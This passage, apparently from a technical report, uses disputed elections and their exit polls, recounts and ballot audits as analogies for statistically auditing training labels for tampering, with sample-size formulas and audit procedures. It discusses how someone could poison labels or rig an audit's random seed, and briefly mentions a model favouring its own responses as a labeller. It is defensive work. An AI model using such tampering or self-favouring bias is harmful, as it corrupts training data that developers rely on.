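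Pooling opinion polls shrinks the sampling error to about a tenth of a point but does not correct for voters who later change their minds or stay at home. A rejection therefore reflects the polls' bias, which the test detects with great confidence. If the same percentages had come from real exit polls of 4,400 people, with the margin of error widened by 50% to allow for clustering, the test would have flagged only Wisconsin.

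Paul and colleagues say that recounts in the flagged states substantiate their findings. But the same surprising result that led to a flag can also lead a candidate to ask for a recount, so only the recount's findings can support the flag. Paul and colleagues report that officials in Wisconsin and Nevada found only minor changes, though Nevada's recount was partial. A partial recount in Michigan found precincts in Detroit whose records did not balance, which a state audit attributed to mistakes by precinct workers. For Pennsylvania, they report a petition but no result. No recount changed a winner. A recount cannot clear an election completely, but all four flags were most likely false alarms.

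### Venezuela, August 2004

In August 2004 Venezuelans voted on whether to remove President Hugo Chávez from office. Officially 40.6% voted Yes, and he stayed. Two exit polls had put Yes at 60.7% and 60.5%. Súmate, which had helped lead the collection of signatures for the referendum, ran the first, and Primero Justicia, an opposition party, ran the second. Paul and colleagues pooled the two polls, and their test easily rejected the null hypothesis. They count this as a success because they regard the referendum as a known case of irregularities. But statisticians still disagree about whether there was fraud, so the case cannot show that the test works.

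*The 2004 Venezuelan Presidential Recall Referendum* (Prado and Sansó, 2011) compared the poll with the count at each voting centre. If a centre's official Yes share is P and the pollsters interviewed t people there, the number of Yes answers should follow a binomial distribution with t trials and probability P. At one centre in the capital, the official count was 44% Yes, but 68 of the 120 people interviewed (57%) said Yes. Under the binomial distribution, the probability of 68 or more Yes answers is 0.35%.

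They then simulated 5,000 polls of the right size for each of 464 centres that used voting machines, and checked whether the real poll fell within the middle 99% of the simulated results. Chance alone should put about five centres outside that range. About 60% of the centres fell outside it, with too many Yes answers. Some of the small centres that used paper ballots had even odder results. At one, the pollsters interviewed 38% of the voters and received 63 Yes answers, although officials counted only 77 Yes votes there in total.

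Working centre by centre rules out the possibility that the pollsters happened to choose centres full of Chávez's opponents. It also avoids the clustering problem, because differences between centres no longer matter. It does not help with differences between the people who answered and those who refused. Prado and Sansó calculate that, for refusals to explain the gap, a third of all the people approached would have to be No voters who refused. That means more than half of the No voters would have to refuse while every Yes voter answered. The gap could also be explained if a third of the Yes answers were false, although people gave them in secret. Late voters are another possible explanation, since most interviewing stopped by 5 p.m. and some centres stayed open until midnight. But if as many people voted in the evening as during the day, only 20% of the evening voters could have voted Yes.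 Prado and Sansó find all these explanations hard to believe, but they have no record of refusals to check against.

Jiménez (2011), in *Forensic Analysis of the Venezuelan Recall Referendum*, raises two objections. One is that interviewers filled quotas by age and sex, so a simple binomial model may not apply. Carriquiry (2011), in *Election Forensics and the 2004 Venezuelan Presidential Recall Referendum*, thinks this does little harm if the quotas matched the voters. The more serious objection is that, in a bitterly divided country, Chávez's supporters may have recognised the interviewers as opposition members and avoided them. Súmate had told its volunteers to hide their affiliation, but nobody knows how well that worked.

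The two polls also disagreed with each other. They had 27 centres in common, and at 8 of these their results differed significantly at the 1% level. Chance would produce less than one such difference on average. So at least one poll was not a simple random sample at those centres, which suggests that the 60% figure overstates how many centres had results that ordinary polling error could not explain. At 7 of the 8 centres, the official result was compatible with at least one of the polls. The polls' national totals were nearly identical, but opponents of Chávez ran both polls, so the agreement could reflect a shared bias. Prado and Sansó also mention a poll by an American firm that had No winning with 55%, though they could find no details of it.

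The dispute remains unresolved. The Carter Center, which observed the referendum, declared it fair. Hausmann and Rigobon (2012), in *In Search of the Black Swan*, combined the polls with the petition signatures and found a pattern compatible with fraud. Jiménez distrusts both the polls and the signatures, but concluded from the vote counts alone that irregularities had favoured the winning side. There is more agreement about the exit polls. Carriquiry writes that a comparison like Prado and Sansó's cannot establish tampering, and Prado and Sansó say the same of their own study.

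### Georgia, October 2024

There is better evidence about the pollster in a more recent dispute, over the parliamentary election in the country of Georgia on 26 October 2024. Officials reported that the ruling party, Georgian Dream, won 54% of the vote. The exit poll by Edison Research (2024) put it at 41%, based on 14,946 voters at 115 polling places. The stated margin of error was 2.5 points, so the gap was about 10 standard errors.

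In a later review, Edison Research (2024) reported that its five earlier exit polls in Georgia had understated Georgian Dream's share by less than 2 points on average. *Statistical and Mathematical Evidence of Rigged Parliamentary Elections in Georgia, 2024* (2024) cites the 2018 presidential election, in which Edison's poll gave the party 40% and the count gave it 39%. Without this record, supporters of the count could blame the disagreement on a habitual bias in Edison's polls. Some media claimed that the polls always put the party 10 to 14 points too low, which Myth Detector's *Disinformation as if Edison Research's exit poll results in US elections* describes as a manipulation.

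The response rate was 38%. Refusals could explain the whole gap only if about 49% of other parties' voters responded, compared with 29% of Georgian Dream's. Such a large difference could appear in one election, but the earlier polls had shown no sign of it.

A second US firm, HarrisX, also found a large gap. According to Civil.ge's *HarrisX Final Georgia 2024 Exit Poll Analysis Reveal Statistically Unexplainable Data Discrepancies*, the firm could not account for at least 172,523 votes, more than 8% of the total, in at least 27 districts. HarrisX says its weighting fully corrects for non-response, but weighting can only correct for known differences, such as too few older voters. It cannot correct for one party's voters being less willing to respond than another party's voters of the same age, sex and district.

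Other checks seemed to support the count. An exit poll for the pro-government channel Imedi gave Georgian Dream 56%, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Georgia election results indicate possible manipulation, two US pollsters say*. Officials recounted the votes at about 12% of polling stations and found no significant change, according to *Final recount confirms Georgia ruling party victory, says electoral commission*. A parallel vote tabulation by ISFED, a Georgian observer group, was also consistent with the official result.

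Yet ISFED refused to publish its estimates. In its *Summary Statement on Georgia's Parliamentary Election on October 26, 2024* (2024), the group explains that the tabulation cannot show whether an election was valid, and that the result did not reflect voters' will. Its observers reported ballot stuffing, multiple voting and vote buying, and saw people keeping track of voters outside 31% of polling stations. Both stuffing incidents it lists took place in Marneuli district, where HarrisX's poll had given Georgian Dream 40% and the official count gave it 80%.

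Like a recount, a parallel tabulation starts from the ballots in the box, so it would not reveal ballots that should not have been there. An exit poll might, because a stuffed ballot has no voter to interview. But some of the abuses that ISFED describes could open a gap between poll and count even if officials counted every ballot correctly. For example, someone who sold a vote to the ruling party might tell the interviewer which party they really preferred. Georgia Today's *OSCE/ODIHR* (2024) also relays international observers' reports of widespread intimidation. Frightened opposition voters may have refused interviews or claimed to support the government, which would make the poll understate the opposition and hide part of a real gap.

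Edison Research concludes that the gap suggests local manipulation, especially in rural areas. The poll's record, the second poll and the observers' reports make that a much stronger inference than Freeman could draw in 2004. Edison's method weakens it slightly, because the estimates also use each polling place's past results, and staff remove or reweight data from places where something looks wrong, including where they see evidence of fraud. These adjustments may improve a forecast, but they make the poll partly dependent on how people used to vote. Ideally, an independent check would also report the raw answers.

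### Venezuela, July 2024

Venezuela's presidential election of July 2024 shows how records from individual voting machines can settle such a dispute. Edison Research's exit poll gave the opposition candidate, Edmundo González, about 65% of the vote. The electoral council declared President Nicolás Maduro the winner with just over 51%, against 44% for González, and never published results by polling station. But opposition volunteers had collected the tally sheets printed by more than 80% of the voting machines, and these gave González about 67%. The government called the sheets forgeries but released no tally sheets of its own.

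The gap between poll and count was about as large as in the 2004 referendum. In 2024, however, there was also a set of tally sheets that anyone could compare, machine by machine, with both the poll and the announced result. The sheets came from the opposition, but they were far more detailed than a poll, and their results were much harder to dismiss as the effect of voters refusing to answer.

### How much refusal each gap would need

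The table uses the formula for differential non-response to compare these disputes on a common scale. For each one, it shows how many times more willing to respond the poll's favoured side would have had to be to produce the whole gap without fraud or other error. It includes the two Ukrainian votes of 2004, with shares again rescaled to two candidates.

| Election | Gap in vote share | Ratio of response rates needed | Other evidence |
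|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2004 | 3 points | 1.14 | Error grew with the interviewer's distance |
| Ukraine, December 2004 | 4 points | 1.16 | The result of this rerun stood |
| Ukraine, November 2004 | 6 points | 1.28 | Investigators documented fraud, and a court annulled the result |
| Georgia, 2024 | 13 points | 1.7 | Observers reported stuffing and pressure, but a parallel tabulation matched the count |
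| Venezuela, 2004 | 20 points | 2.2 | Statisticians still disagree |
| Venezuela, 2024 | 21 points | 2.4 | Tally sheets supported the poll |

A ratio of about 1.15 seems to be within the range of ordinary polling, but it is enough to reverse the apparent winner of a close race. Much larger ratios need a special explanation, which sometimes exists. In Venezuela in 2004, for example, a partisan organisation polled a polarised country and might well have met far more refusals from one side. Six elections are too few to set a threshold, and people study disputed elections because something looked wrong. Still, the ratio is more informative than a p-value, because every p-value in the table is small enough to rule out chance.

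An auditor of training labels could use the same scale. Past audits of trusted data, like Edison's five earlier polls in Georgia, would show how large a difference to expect when nobody has tampered with the labels.

### What observers conclude from a gap

The pollsters who ran the US exit polls have said repeatedly that they did not design the polls to verify elections. Freeman objects that a poll may serve a purpose its designers did not intend if outsiders can examine the raw data and methods. He points to Germany, where exit polls in three national elections differed from the count by an average of only 0.26 points per party. The German pollsters also publish their unadjusted figures. These results show that exit polls can be very accurate, but they do not establish the accuracy of any other poll.

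Specialists in checking elections give polls a limited role. Carriquiry considers comparing a believable poll with the count useful for flagging elections where something may have gone wrong. To find out whether the right candidate won, she turns to audits in which people hand-count paper ballots in randomly chosen precincts. California requires this in at least 1% of precincts, but she notes that no fixed percentage is enough for every election, because a closer result needs a larger sample.

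Such an audit requires a paper record and someone willing to examine it. Venezuela's voting machines printed a receipt for every voter in 2004. Officials kept the receipts in sealed boxes, but nobody ever analysed most of them.

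## Designing the label audit: what to sample and who should label it

Venezuela's sealed ballot boxes held a paper record that auditors could have compared with the machines' totals. Training labels are easier to check because a developer can look up any item and its recorded label in seconds. But the developer first has to decide whether to check existing items or new ones, how to choose them, and who should label them, since a larger sample will not make up for a bad decision on any of these.

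### Election checks that sample records

In a parallel vote tabulation, or quick count, observers visit a random sample of polling stations, copy each station's announced result, and use these to project the national result. If the official total differs from the projection by more than sampling error allows, someone may have changed the figures after they left the polling stations. Observers do not question voters, so refusals cannot bias the projection.

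The Carter Center and the Organization of American States ran a quick count of Venezuela's 2004 referendum. It came within 1% of the official result, according to the Carter Center's *Observing the Venezuela Presidential Recall Referendum*. Súmate reported a similar result from its own quick count, although its exit poll had put Yes about 20 points higher. The observers copied what the voting machines printed, so if the machines had recorded votes wrongly, the quick count would have reproduced the error.

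A developer can run the same kind of check by drawing a random sample of labels and comparing each with the annotator's original submission, stored where the people who handle the file cannot edit it. The two should be identical, so there is no honest disagreement to allow for, and nobody has to label anything again. If someone changed 1% of the labels after submission, a random sample of 300 would include at least one changed label 95% of the time. The check cannot catch a dishonest annotator or a vendor who told annotators which responses to prefer.

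In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until the evidence for the announced winner is strong enough, which in a very close race can mean counting every ballot. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to detect a wrong outcome. The US National Academy of Sciences and the American Statistical Association recommend such audits, according to *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020).

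In a ballot-polling audit, officials look only at the sampled ballots and check whether they favour the announced winner. They need a list of the storage boxes and the number of ballots in each, but nothing from the voting machines. The US states of Georgia and Virginia have run ballot-polling audits statewide, as *PROVIDENCE* (2022) notes. In a ballot-comparison audit, officials compare each sampled ballot with the machine's record of it.

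Matching greatly reduces the sample an audit needs. In *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026) explain that halving the winning margin doubles the number of ballots needed for ballot comparison but quadruples the number needed for ballot polling. For a 1% margin in Connecticut and a 5% risk limit, they estimate that ballot comparison needs around 1,200 ballots. By a standard approximation, ballot polling would need about 60,000.

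### Why matching individual labels is stronger

A fresh-sample design, like ballot polling, measures only totals. A relabelling design works like ballot comparison, in which individual items are checked against their records. Suppose half of a set's honest labels are "first response" and half are "second response", and someone changes 4% of all labels from first to second. The recorded share of "first response" falls from 50% to 46%. In a fresh sample of 1,000 items, the share of "first response" has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the expected gap of 4 points between the sample and the record is about 2.5 standard errors.

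Now suppose the auditors relabel 1,000 items from the set instead, and honestly disagree with 10% of untampered labels, equally often in each direction. They count the items they label "first" that are labelled "second" in the file, and subtract the number with the opposite disagreement. Without tampering, the difference as a share of the sample should be about zero, with a standard error of √(0.10/1,000), or 1 percentage point. The same tampering now produces a gap of 4 standard errors, or about 9 if honest disagreement is only 2%.

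Relabelling has this advantage because it compares each item's new label with its original one, so it doesn't matter if the sample happens to contain more items of one class. The advantage shrinks as honest disagreement grows, and in this example it disappears at 25%. Relabelling works especially well for ballots because two people reading the same paper ballot rarely disagree. Even when labels are very subjective, relabelling can reveal reversals that cancel out in the totals.

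A training file can give every item an identifier, which makes it easy to match an audited item to its original record. Election officials often cannot match ballots to records so easily, because many machines drop ballots into a bin in random order to protect voters' privacy. Finding one particular ballot then means looking through half the batch on average. Exit pollsters cannot match responses to ballots at all, because ballots are secret.

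### When a fresh sample is still needed

Relabelling cannot detect deleted items. Suppose a developer collects 100,000 customer messages, of which 10,000 are complaints, and someone deletes 2,000 of the complaints. Every remaining label is correct, so relabelling finds nothing, but the share of complaints has fallen from 10% to 8.2%. If auditors label a fresh sample of 2,000 messages from the original source, the expected gap between the share of complaints in that sample and the share in the training set is about three standard errors. The same comparison can reveal that someone added items or chose them selectively, if this changed the overall shares.

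A fresh sample has to come from the same source and period as the training set and pass through the same filters. Customers may complain more in December than in June, and a rule like NVIDIA's, which drops items that annotators disagree on, changes the mix of items without any tampering. If the original source is no longer available, a fresh sample may mostly measure how the world has changed since the training set was collected.

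An independent list of everything the developer sent for labelling is often more useful. Election auditors call the equivalent a ballot manifest, and they need it to give every ballot the right chance of selection. Fuller and colleagues warn that errors in the manifest about as large as the winning margin can invalidate an audit. They estimate that counting ballots for the manifest takes 95% to 99% of audit time in large US states at moderate margins. A computer can compare the list with the training file almost instantly, and would find all 2,000 missing complaints without any new labels.

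It is safer to draw the audit sample from the training file than from the source list, because an auditor who starts from the source list will never reach an invented item. The same problem can arise in the election audit that Fuller and colleagues propose, in which officials pick a paper ballot, read the identifier printed on it and look up the machine's record. If several ballots carry the same identifier, they all lead to one record, and an attacker can insert false records that no ballot leads to. It is also safer to compare the whole training file with the source list and check every identifier for duplicates.

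### Planted items

Many companies mix questions with known answers into annotators' work. These planted items let a developer stop a careless annotator after a day instead of discovering the problem in the finished set. They usually have clear answers, so they show whether someone understands the task but reveal little about how that person labels difficult items. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), for instance, took four test questions from examples on which earlier labellers had agreed strongly.

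Planted items can reveal tampering only if annotators cannot tell them apart from the rest. If an annotator reverses a random 10% of labels, including those on planted items, 20 planted items have an 88% chance of catching at least one reversal. If the annotator recognises half of them and labels those correctly, the chance falls to 65%. If the annotator recognises and correctly labels all of them, the chance is zero, and the perfect score makes the rest of the work look trustworthy. Recognition becomes more likely when a developer reuses the same items or when many annotators can compare notes.

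An audit sample avoids this problem because its items are chosen after the annotators have done their work. The table compares what each design can detect.

| What someone did | Fresh sample | Relabelling | Planted items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed labels mainly in one direction while annotating | Yes, if the shares shift enough | Yes | Only if the annotator does not recognise them |
| Reversed equal numbers in each direction while annotating | No | Yes | Only if the annotator does not recognise them |
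| Edited labels in the finished file | Only if the shares shift | Yes | Only if the developer checks them again in that file |
| Added or removed correctly labelled items | Only if the shares shift | No | No |

For most label audits, relabelling is the best main method, with a source list to detect missing or added items. Planting items during annotation also helps, and a fresh sample is worth the extra effort when there is no trustworthy source list.

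### Venezuela's two audits of August 2004

A relabelling audit is convincing only if nobody could steer the sample away from the altered labels. Venezuela's electoral council held two audits of the 2004 referendum, comparing the paper receipts in the ballot boxes with the machines' results, and critics attacked the choice of sample in both.

The council planned to audit 192 machines, 1% of the total, on voting day, 15 August. The draw took place at 4 p.m. so that nobody would know too early which machines the auditors would check. It used a computer program that generates random numbers from a starting number, called a seed. According to The Carter Center, the government's side supplied two digits of the seed and the opposition the other two.

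The rest of the audit went badly. The draw covered only machines in state capitals, because auditors could not have reached rural areas in time. The instructions appeared three days before the vote, and many auditors did not understand them. Carter Center observers watched the audit at six sites and saw only one auditor count the receipts.

Delfino and Salas (2011), in *Analysis of the 2004 Venezuela Referendum*, report that only 26 of the 192 audits took place with both opposition witnesses and international observers present. At the centres where those 26 took place, the number of people who had signed the petition against Chávez averaged 54% of the number of votes cast, compared with 37% across all 192. In a simulation, they estimated the probability of such a high average at 1 in 50 million. Whatever the reason, the completed audits were no longer a random sample. The same can happen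 in a label audit if auditors finish only the items they find easy, so the developer should report every drawn item that has no audit label.

The council held a second audit three days later, but the opposition refused to take part. The Carter Center's *Audit of the Results of the Presidential Recall Referendum in Venezuela* (2004) describes how council staff drew 150 of 8,141 polling stations, plus 50 reserves, at a ceremony on live television. International observers accompanied the boxes to a central site, and auditors sorted more than 135,000 receipts. The receipts differed from the machines' results by about 0.1%, with no bias towards either side.

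Hausmann and Rigobon argued that this result was compatible with massive fraud. Suppose someone had rigged the machines at 3,000 of the 4,580 computerised voting centres. An audit confined to the other 1,580 would find nothing wrong. The council had insisted on using its own program and computer, and a pro-government member had chosen the seed. Since a program always draws the same sample from the same seed, anyone who knew the seed before the vote could have worked out which centres to leave alone.

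Their evidence was an estimate that each petition signature went with about 10% more Yes votes at audited centres than elsewhere. They then drew 1,000 random samples from the unaudited centres, and fewer than 1% gave a difference that large in the same direction. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because, in the same regression, Yes votes rose less steeply with the number of registered voters at the audited centres, which pulls the estimated Yes vote there the other way.

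The Carter Center replied in its *Report on an Analysis of the Representativeness of the Second Audit Sample* that it had run the program with 1,020 different seeds, and that every polling station appeared in at least 14 of the resulting samples. The real sample also looked typical. In the real sample, 41.6% voted Yes, compared with 42.2% at all computerised centres, and the correlation between signatures and Yes votes was almost the same as nationwide.

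These tests show that the program could select any station, but they don't show whether someone knew the seed in advance. The Center confirmed that the same seed always gives the same sample. Hausmann and Rigobon also point out that the correlation proves little, because it wouldn't change if someone removed the same fraction of Yes votes everywhere.

A better reply came from the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a US think tank. In *Black Swans, Conspiracy Theories, and the Quixotic Search for Fraud* (2004), Weisbrot, Rosnick and Tucker noted that if the audit had covered only honest centres, chosen at random, those centres should have shown the true result. If 59% of the country had voted Yes, the chance of finding only 41.6% Yes in the sample would have been less than 1 in 28 billion trillion. Even if Yes had won with 50.1%, the chance would have been about 1 in 1.4 million.

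The honest centres could instead have been Chávez strongholds, but in the 2000 presidential election he won 61.8% of the vote at the audited centres, close to his 61.4% nationally. To hide a stolen referendum, the council would have needed centres that were typical in 2000 but unusually favourable to Chávez in 2004. This makes it very unlikely that fraud changed the outcome, and Carriquiry calls the conclusion that fraud occurred "somewhat of a stretch". However, the sample was too small to rule out fraud of two or three percentage points.

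Delfino and Salas object that the council chose the sample for an audit of its own work, and that nobody called the witnesses who had signed the seals on the boxes to confirm that the seals were intact. Drawing the sample with a seed from a source that neither side controlled would have answered the main objection in advance.

### Fixing the labels before the draw

In a label audit, the labels must be final before anyone can know which items the auditors will check. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) describes a similar requirement for ballot-comparison audits, where the voting system must commit to its reading of each ballot. Auditors then confirm that those readings add up to the announced result and check a random sample of them against the paper ballots.

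A developer can commit to a set of labels with a cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single label changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same one. The hash lets outsiders detect later changes without seeing the data. Nobody appears to have published a complete procedure of this kind for auditing training labels, but these steps combine standard tools:

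1. The developer freezes the file, including each item's identifier, recorded label, annotator, vendor and batch, and freezes the source list with it.
2. The developer publishes the hash somewhere that keeps a dated copy, together with the sample size, the program for the draw and the rule for raising an alarm.
3. The same announcement names a future public event that will supply the seed, such as a particular lottery draw or the output at a set time of a randomness beacon, a service that regularly publishes random numbers.
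4. After the event, anyone with the list of identifiers can run the program and confirm which items belong in the sample.
5. The auditors label those items without seeing the recorded labels, and publish a hash of their own answers before anyone compares the two.
6. Before training, someone outside the labelling team checks that the training file still has the published hash.

The hash of the label file serves the same purpose as the seals on ballot boxes. Once the developer has published it, an insider who learns which items are in the sample cannot correct them unnoticed. The hash of the audit labels prevents auditors from revising their answers to match the file. The developer can still make legitimate corrections, but should then publish a new hash, draw a new sample and disclose the number of versions so far. Otherwise a dishonest developer could keep trying until an audit passed.

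The source of the seed matters because a computer can try many seeds quickly. Suppose someone has altered 2% of the labels and the audit sample has 500 items. Only about 1 sample in 24,000 would contain no altered label, but a person free to choose the seed could try 100,000 seeds and expect to find about four such samples. Sharing the choice between two sides is only a partial fix, because the side that speaks second can still choose. In the draw on 15 August, that side could in principle have chosen among 100 samples. If the seed comes from a lottery draw held after the hash is published, nobody can choose it.

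### Dividing the sample among annotators, vendors and classes

A simple random sample can contain very little from the part of a set where tampering is most likely. If one vendor supplied 90,000 labels and another supplied 10,000, a sample of 1,000 will include only about 100 from the smaller one. A stratified sample draws a chosen number from each group, for example 500 from each vendor. The auditors can then measure both vendors equally well, but to describe the whole set they have to weight each vendor's result by its share of the labels. If they disagree with 10% of the larger vendor's labels and 18% of the smaller vendor's, the overall rate is 10.8%, not the 14% they would get by pooling the sample.

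*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports a small audit of this type. An automatic detector had flagged cases in which an AI agent silently corrected a faulty result from a tool. Two annotators, who could not see the detector's labels, judged 30 of the 1,020 flagged cases and 30 of the 2,148 others. The estimate of how many silent corrections the detector had found counted each sampled flagged case as 34 cases and each of the other sampled cases as about 72. A simple random sample of 60 would have contained only about 19 flagged cases.

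Stratifying by recorded class ensures that a rare class, such as toxic messages, gets enough audit labels. Stratifying by batch can reveal tampering on a particular day or during a particular delivery. Stratifying by annotator is harder. NVIDIA's preference set had more than 6,400 annotators, so even one audit label for each would require a large audit. A developer could instead group annotators by vendor or start date, and sample more heavily from those who labelled the most items. The published plan should list the groups and their sample sizes. Every item should have some chance of selection, because otherwise an attacker who reads the plan will know which items are safe to tamper with.

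Items from the same batch tend to share the same problems, just as neighbours tend to vote alike, so auditing whole batches can require checking far more items than sampling them individually. For the 1% margin in Connecticut, Fuller and colleagues report that auditors who checked whole batches would have to read more than 500,000 ballots instead of about 1,200.

### Choosing and instructing the auditors

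Auditors should be different people from the original annotators and should work for a different employer. Hiring a second vendor is not enough if both vendors recruit from the same online platforms. Annotator accounts are also rented out, so one person can work under several names. The developer should therefore verify who the auditors are and keep their identities from the vendors whose work they check.

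Auditors should not see the recorded labels, because people tend to build on an answer already in front of them. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), annotators labelled videos using a model's suggestions, editing many of the suggestions but rarely deleting one outright. The paper cautions that even annotators who actively edit may be anchored, since they may adjust the model's proposals without considering an independent alternative. Auditors who only confirm or correct recorded labels would probably miss errors for the same reason.

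The auditors also need the instructions that the developer wrote for the original annotators. In the audit of silent corrections, the two annotators agreed on which value the agent had used in 32 of 35 cases, but on whether a case counted as a silent correction in only 24 of 42. Much of the disagreement came from a rule that excluded cases in which the agent repeated its request to the tool, which one annotator seems to have missed in eight cases.

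Auditors should get the labelling instructions directly from the developer. If a dishonest vendor told its annotators to favour certain responses, auditors who received the vendor's version would reproduce the bias and the audit would not detect it. The audit should also combine labels the same way the original labelling did. If each recorded label is the majority of three opinions, the audit label should be too, or the auditors' individual mistakes will add to the disagreement.

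Unreliable auditors can be expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) describes a study of ambiguous pronouns in which the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of 41 crowdworkers. They had paid all 41, so the cost of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 and were more accurate in a small pilot, although the difference was not statistically significant. Whoever runs a label audit should test the auditors before they start, on items from outside the sample. Dropping auditors later because they often disagree with the recorded labels would remove the evidence the audit is meant to collect.

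### When annotators and auditors ask a language model

Two groups of people are not independent if both get their answers from the same language model. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of these, 44 had noticed workers using language models, as had 60% of the researchers with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing. Nine respondents said they had used generative AI to answer parts of the survey.

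These figures come from tasks that require writing, where style can reveal that a worker used a model. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that most methods of detecting AI text do not work on multiple-choice labels, because labels contain no style.

Ordinary quality checks may not help either. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Bots Can Manipulate Online Polls, New Research Shows* reports an experiment by the political scientist Sean Westwood, who built an AI system that completes online surveys. It imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors, and passed standard quality checks 99.8% of the time. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such fake respondents could have changed who led in polls from the last week before the 2024 US election. Unlike interviewers at polling stations, pollsters who recruit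 people online face this problem, and so do developers who hire auditors online.

Using different models does not guarantee independence, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of benchmark results and 60% on another. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. People also share errors, but apparently less. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

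To see how this affects an audit, suppose that an annotator and an auditor each give the wrong one of two labels for a share p of items, and that their errors have a correlation of ρ. They then disagree on a share

2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

of items. With p = 10% and independent errors, they disagree on 18%. With ρ = 0.36, they disagree on only 11.5%. If someone now reverses a random 5% of the recorded labels, the disagreement rises to about 15%. A developer who expects 18%, from earlier audits in which everyone worked unaided, would see nothing suspicious.

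A correlation of 0.36 is realistic. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found this value between models of the same family, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement of a claim from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier that share rose slightly. The accuracy of the auditing model therefore matters at least as much as which company built it.

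A developer can correct the expected rate of disagreement by testing the same auditors on labels known to be honest. That does not help if the auditors secretly consult the model that biased the labels. For example, if GPT-4 labelled a set and favoured its own responses, auditors who consulted GPT-4 would tend to approve those labels.

Zhang and colleagues offer a partial remedy in which the developer asks a model to label the same items, then measures whether two people agree with each other more than the model's answers would predict. People who only copy the model score close to zero, and those who use their own judgement score higher. The method worked well in simulations where cheats copied a model or guessed at random. It is less reliable against someone who works out an honest answer and then mixes it with the model's.

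For an audit sample of a few hundred or a few thousand items, it may be simpler to have the auditors work in a supervised room without internet access. At the rate paid to the local students in the pronoun study, 1,000 audit labels would cost about $690, plus the room and supervision.

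## Running the test: statistics, sample sizes and a worked example

Audit labels cost about $690 per 1,000, so the sample size determines most of an audit's cost. An invented example shows how much the required sample size depends on the test. A training set has 50,000 binary labels, half of them positive before tampering. Someone flips 1,000 labels (2% of the set) from positive to negative, leaving 24,000 positive labels (48%) and 26,000 negative ones.

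Unless stated otherwise, each test below is one-sided at the 5% level, and each sample is large enough for 80% power. Because the tests are one-sided, only a gap in the suspected direction can count as a sign of tampering.

### Comparing the overall share in a fresh sample

In a fresh-sample design, the auditors should find about 50% positive, while the file has 48%. The one-proportion test used for exit polls applies directly. The alarm sounds if the auditors' share is more than 1.645 standard errors above the recorded share. For 80% power, the expected share has to lie another 0.842 standard errors above that threshold. Solving for the sample size gives

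n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²,

where p₀ is the share expected without tampering and p₁ the share expected with it. The US standards agency gives this formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, with the example of a factory manager who wants a 90% chance of noticing that defects have risen from 10% to 20%. The manager has to inspect about 102 items. With p₀ = 48% and p₁ = 50%, the formula gives about 3,860 audit labels.

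This calculation treats 48% as the exact share to expect from the source. But the training set is usually a sample from that source too, and its own share varies by chance, with a standard error of 0.22 points. The two-proportion test allows for both samples:

z = (p̂ − P) / √(p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n + 1/N)),

where p̂ is the positive share among the n audit labels, P the share among the N recorded labels and p̄ the share in both sets combined. The auditors now need about 4,200 labels. The correction matters more for smaller gaps. If only 1% of labels were flipped, the requirement would rise from 15,500 to 22,400.

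If the attacker flips equal numbers in each direction, there is no gap to detect, and no sample size is enough.

### Relabelling with a perfect auditor

Suppose the auditors relabel items already in the set and never make a mistake. A single disagreement then proves that a recorded label is wrong, so the audit detects tampering if the sample includes a flipped label. If 2% of the labels are flipped, the chance that n random items include none is about 0.98ⁿ. With 149 items it falls to 4.9%, so 149 audit labels give a 95% chance of finding at least one flip, and 80 labels give an 80% chance.

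The formula 0.98ⁿ comes from the binomial distribution, which describes independent draws. Auditors don't check the same item twice, so the exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. With 50,000 items, the required sample size is still 149. In a batch of 1,000 items with 20 flips, it falls to 138, because each unflipped label the auditors check raises the proportion of flips among the rest.

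Perfect auditors are realistic only when a computer compares the file with annotators' original submissions, or when anyone can verify the right label.

### Relabelling when people honestly disagree

If careful auditors are known to disagree with 10% of honest labels, flipping 2% of the labels raises the expected disagreement rate only to 11.6%, as calculated earlier. The same sample-size formula, with p₀ = 10% and p₁ = 11.6%, gives about 2,275 audit labels, 28 times as many as a perfect auditor would need for the same power.

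The exact binomial test turns this into a rule. If nobody tampered, the probability of x or more disagreements among n labels is

Pr(X ≥ x) = Σ C(n, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from x to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 2,275 labels, this probability first drops below 5% at 252 disagreements, so the alarm sounds at 252. Without tampering, the auditors should find about 228 disagreements. With it, they should find about 264, and the exact power is 79%.

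Clear labelling guidelines reduce honest disagreement, so the audit needs far fewer labels. About 420 would be enough if honest disagreement were 2% instead of 10%. If the developer assumes 10% but the true rate is 11%, 47% of audits of untampered data will reach the alarm threshold of 252 disagreements.

### McNemar's test for lopsided disagreement

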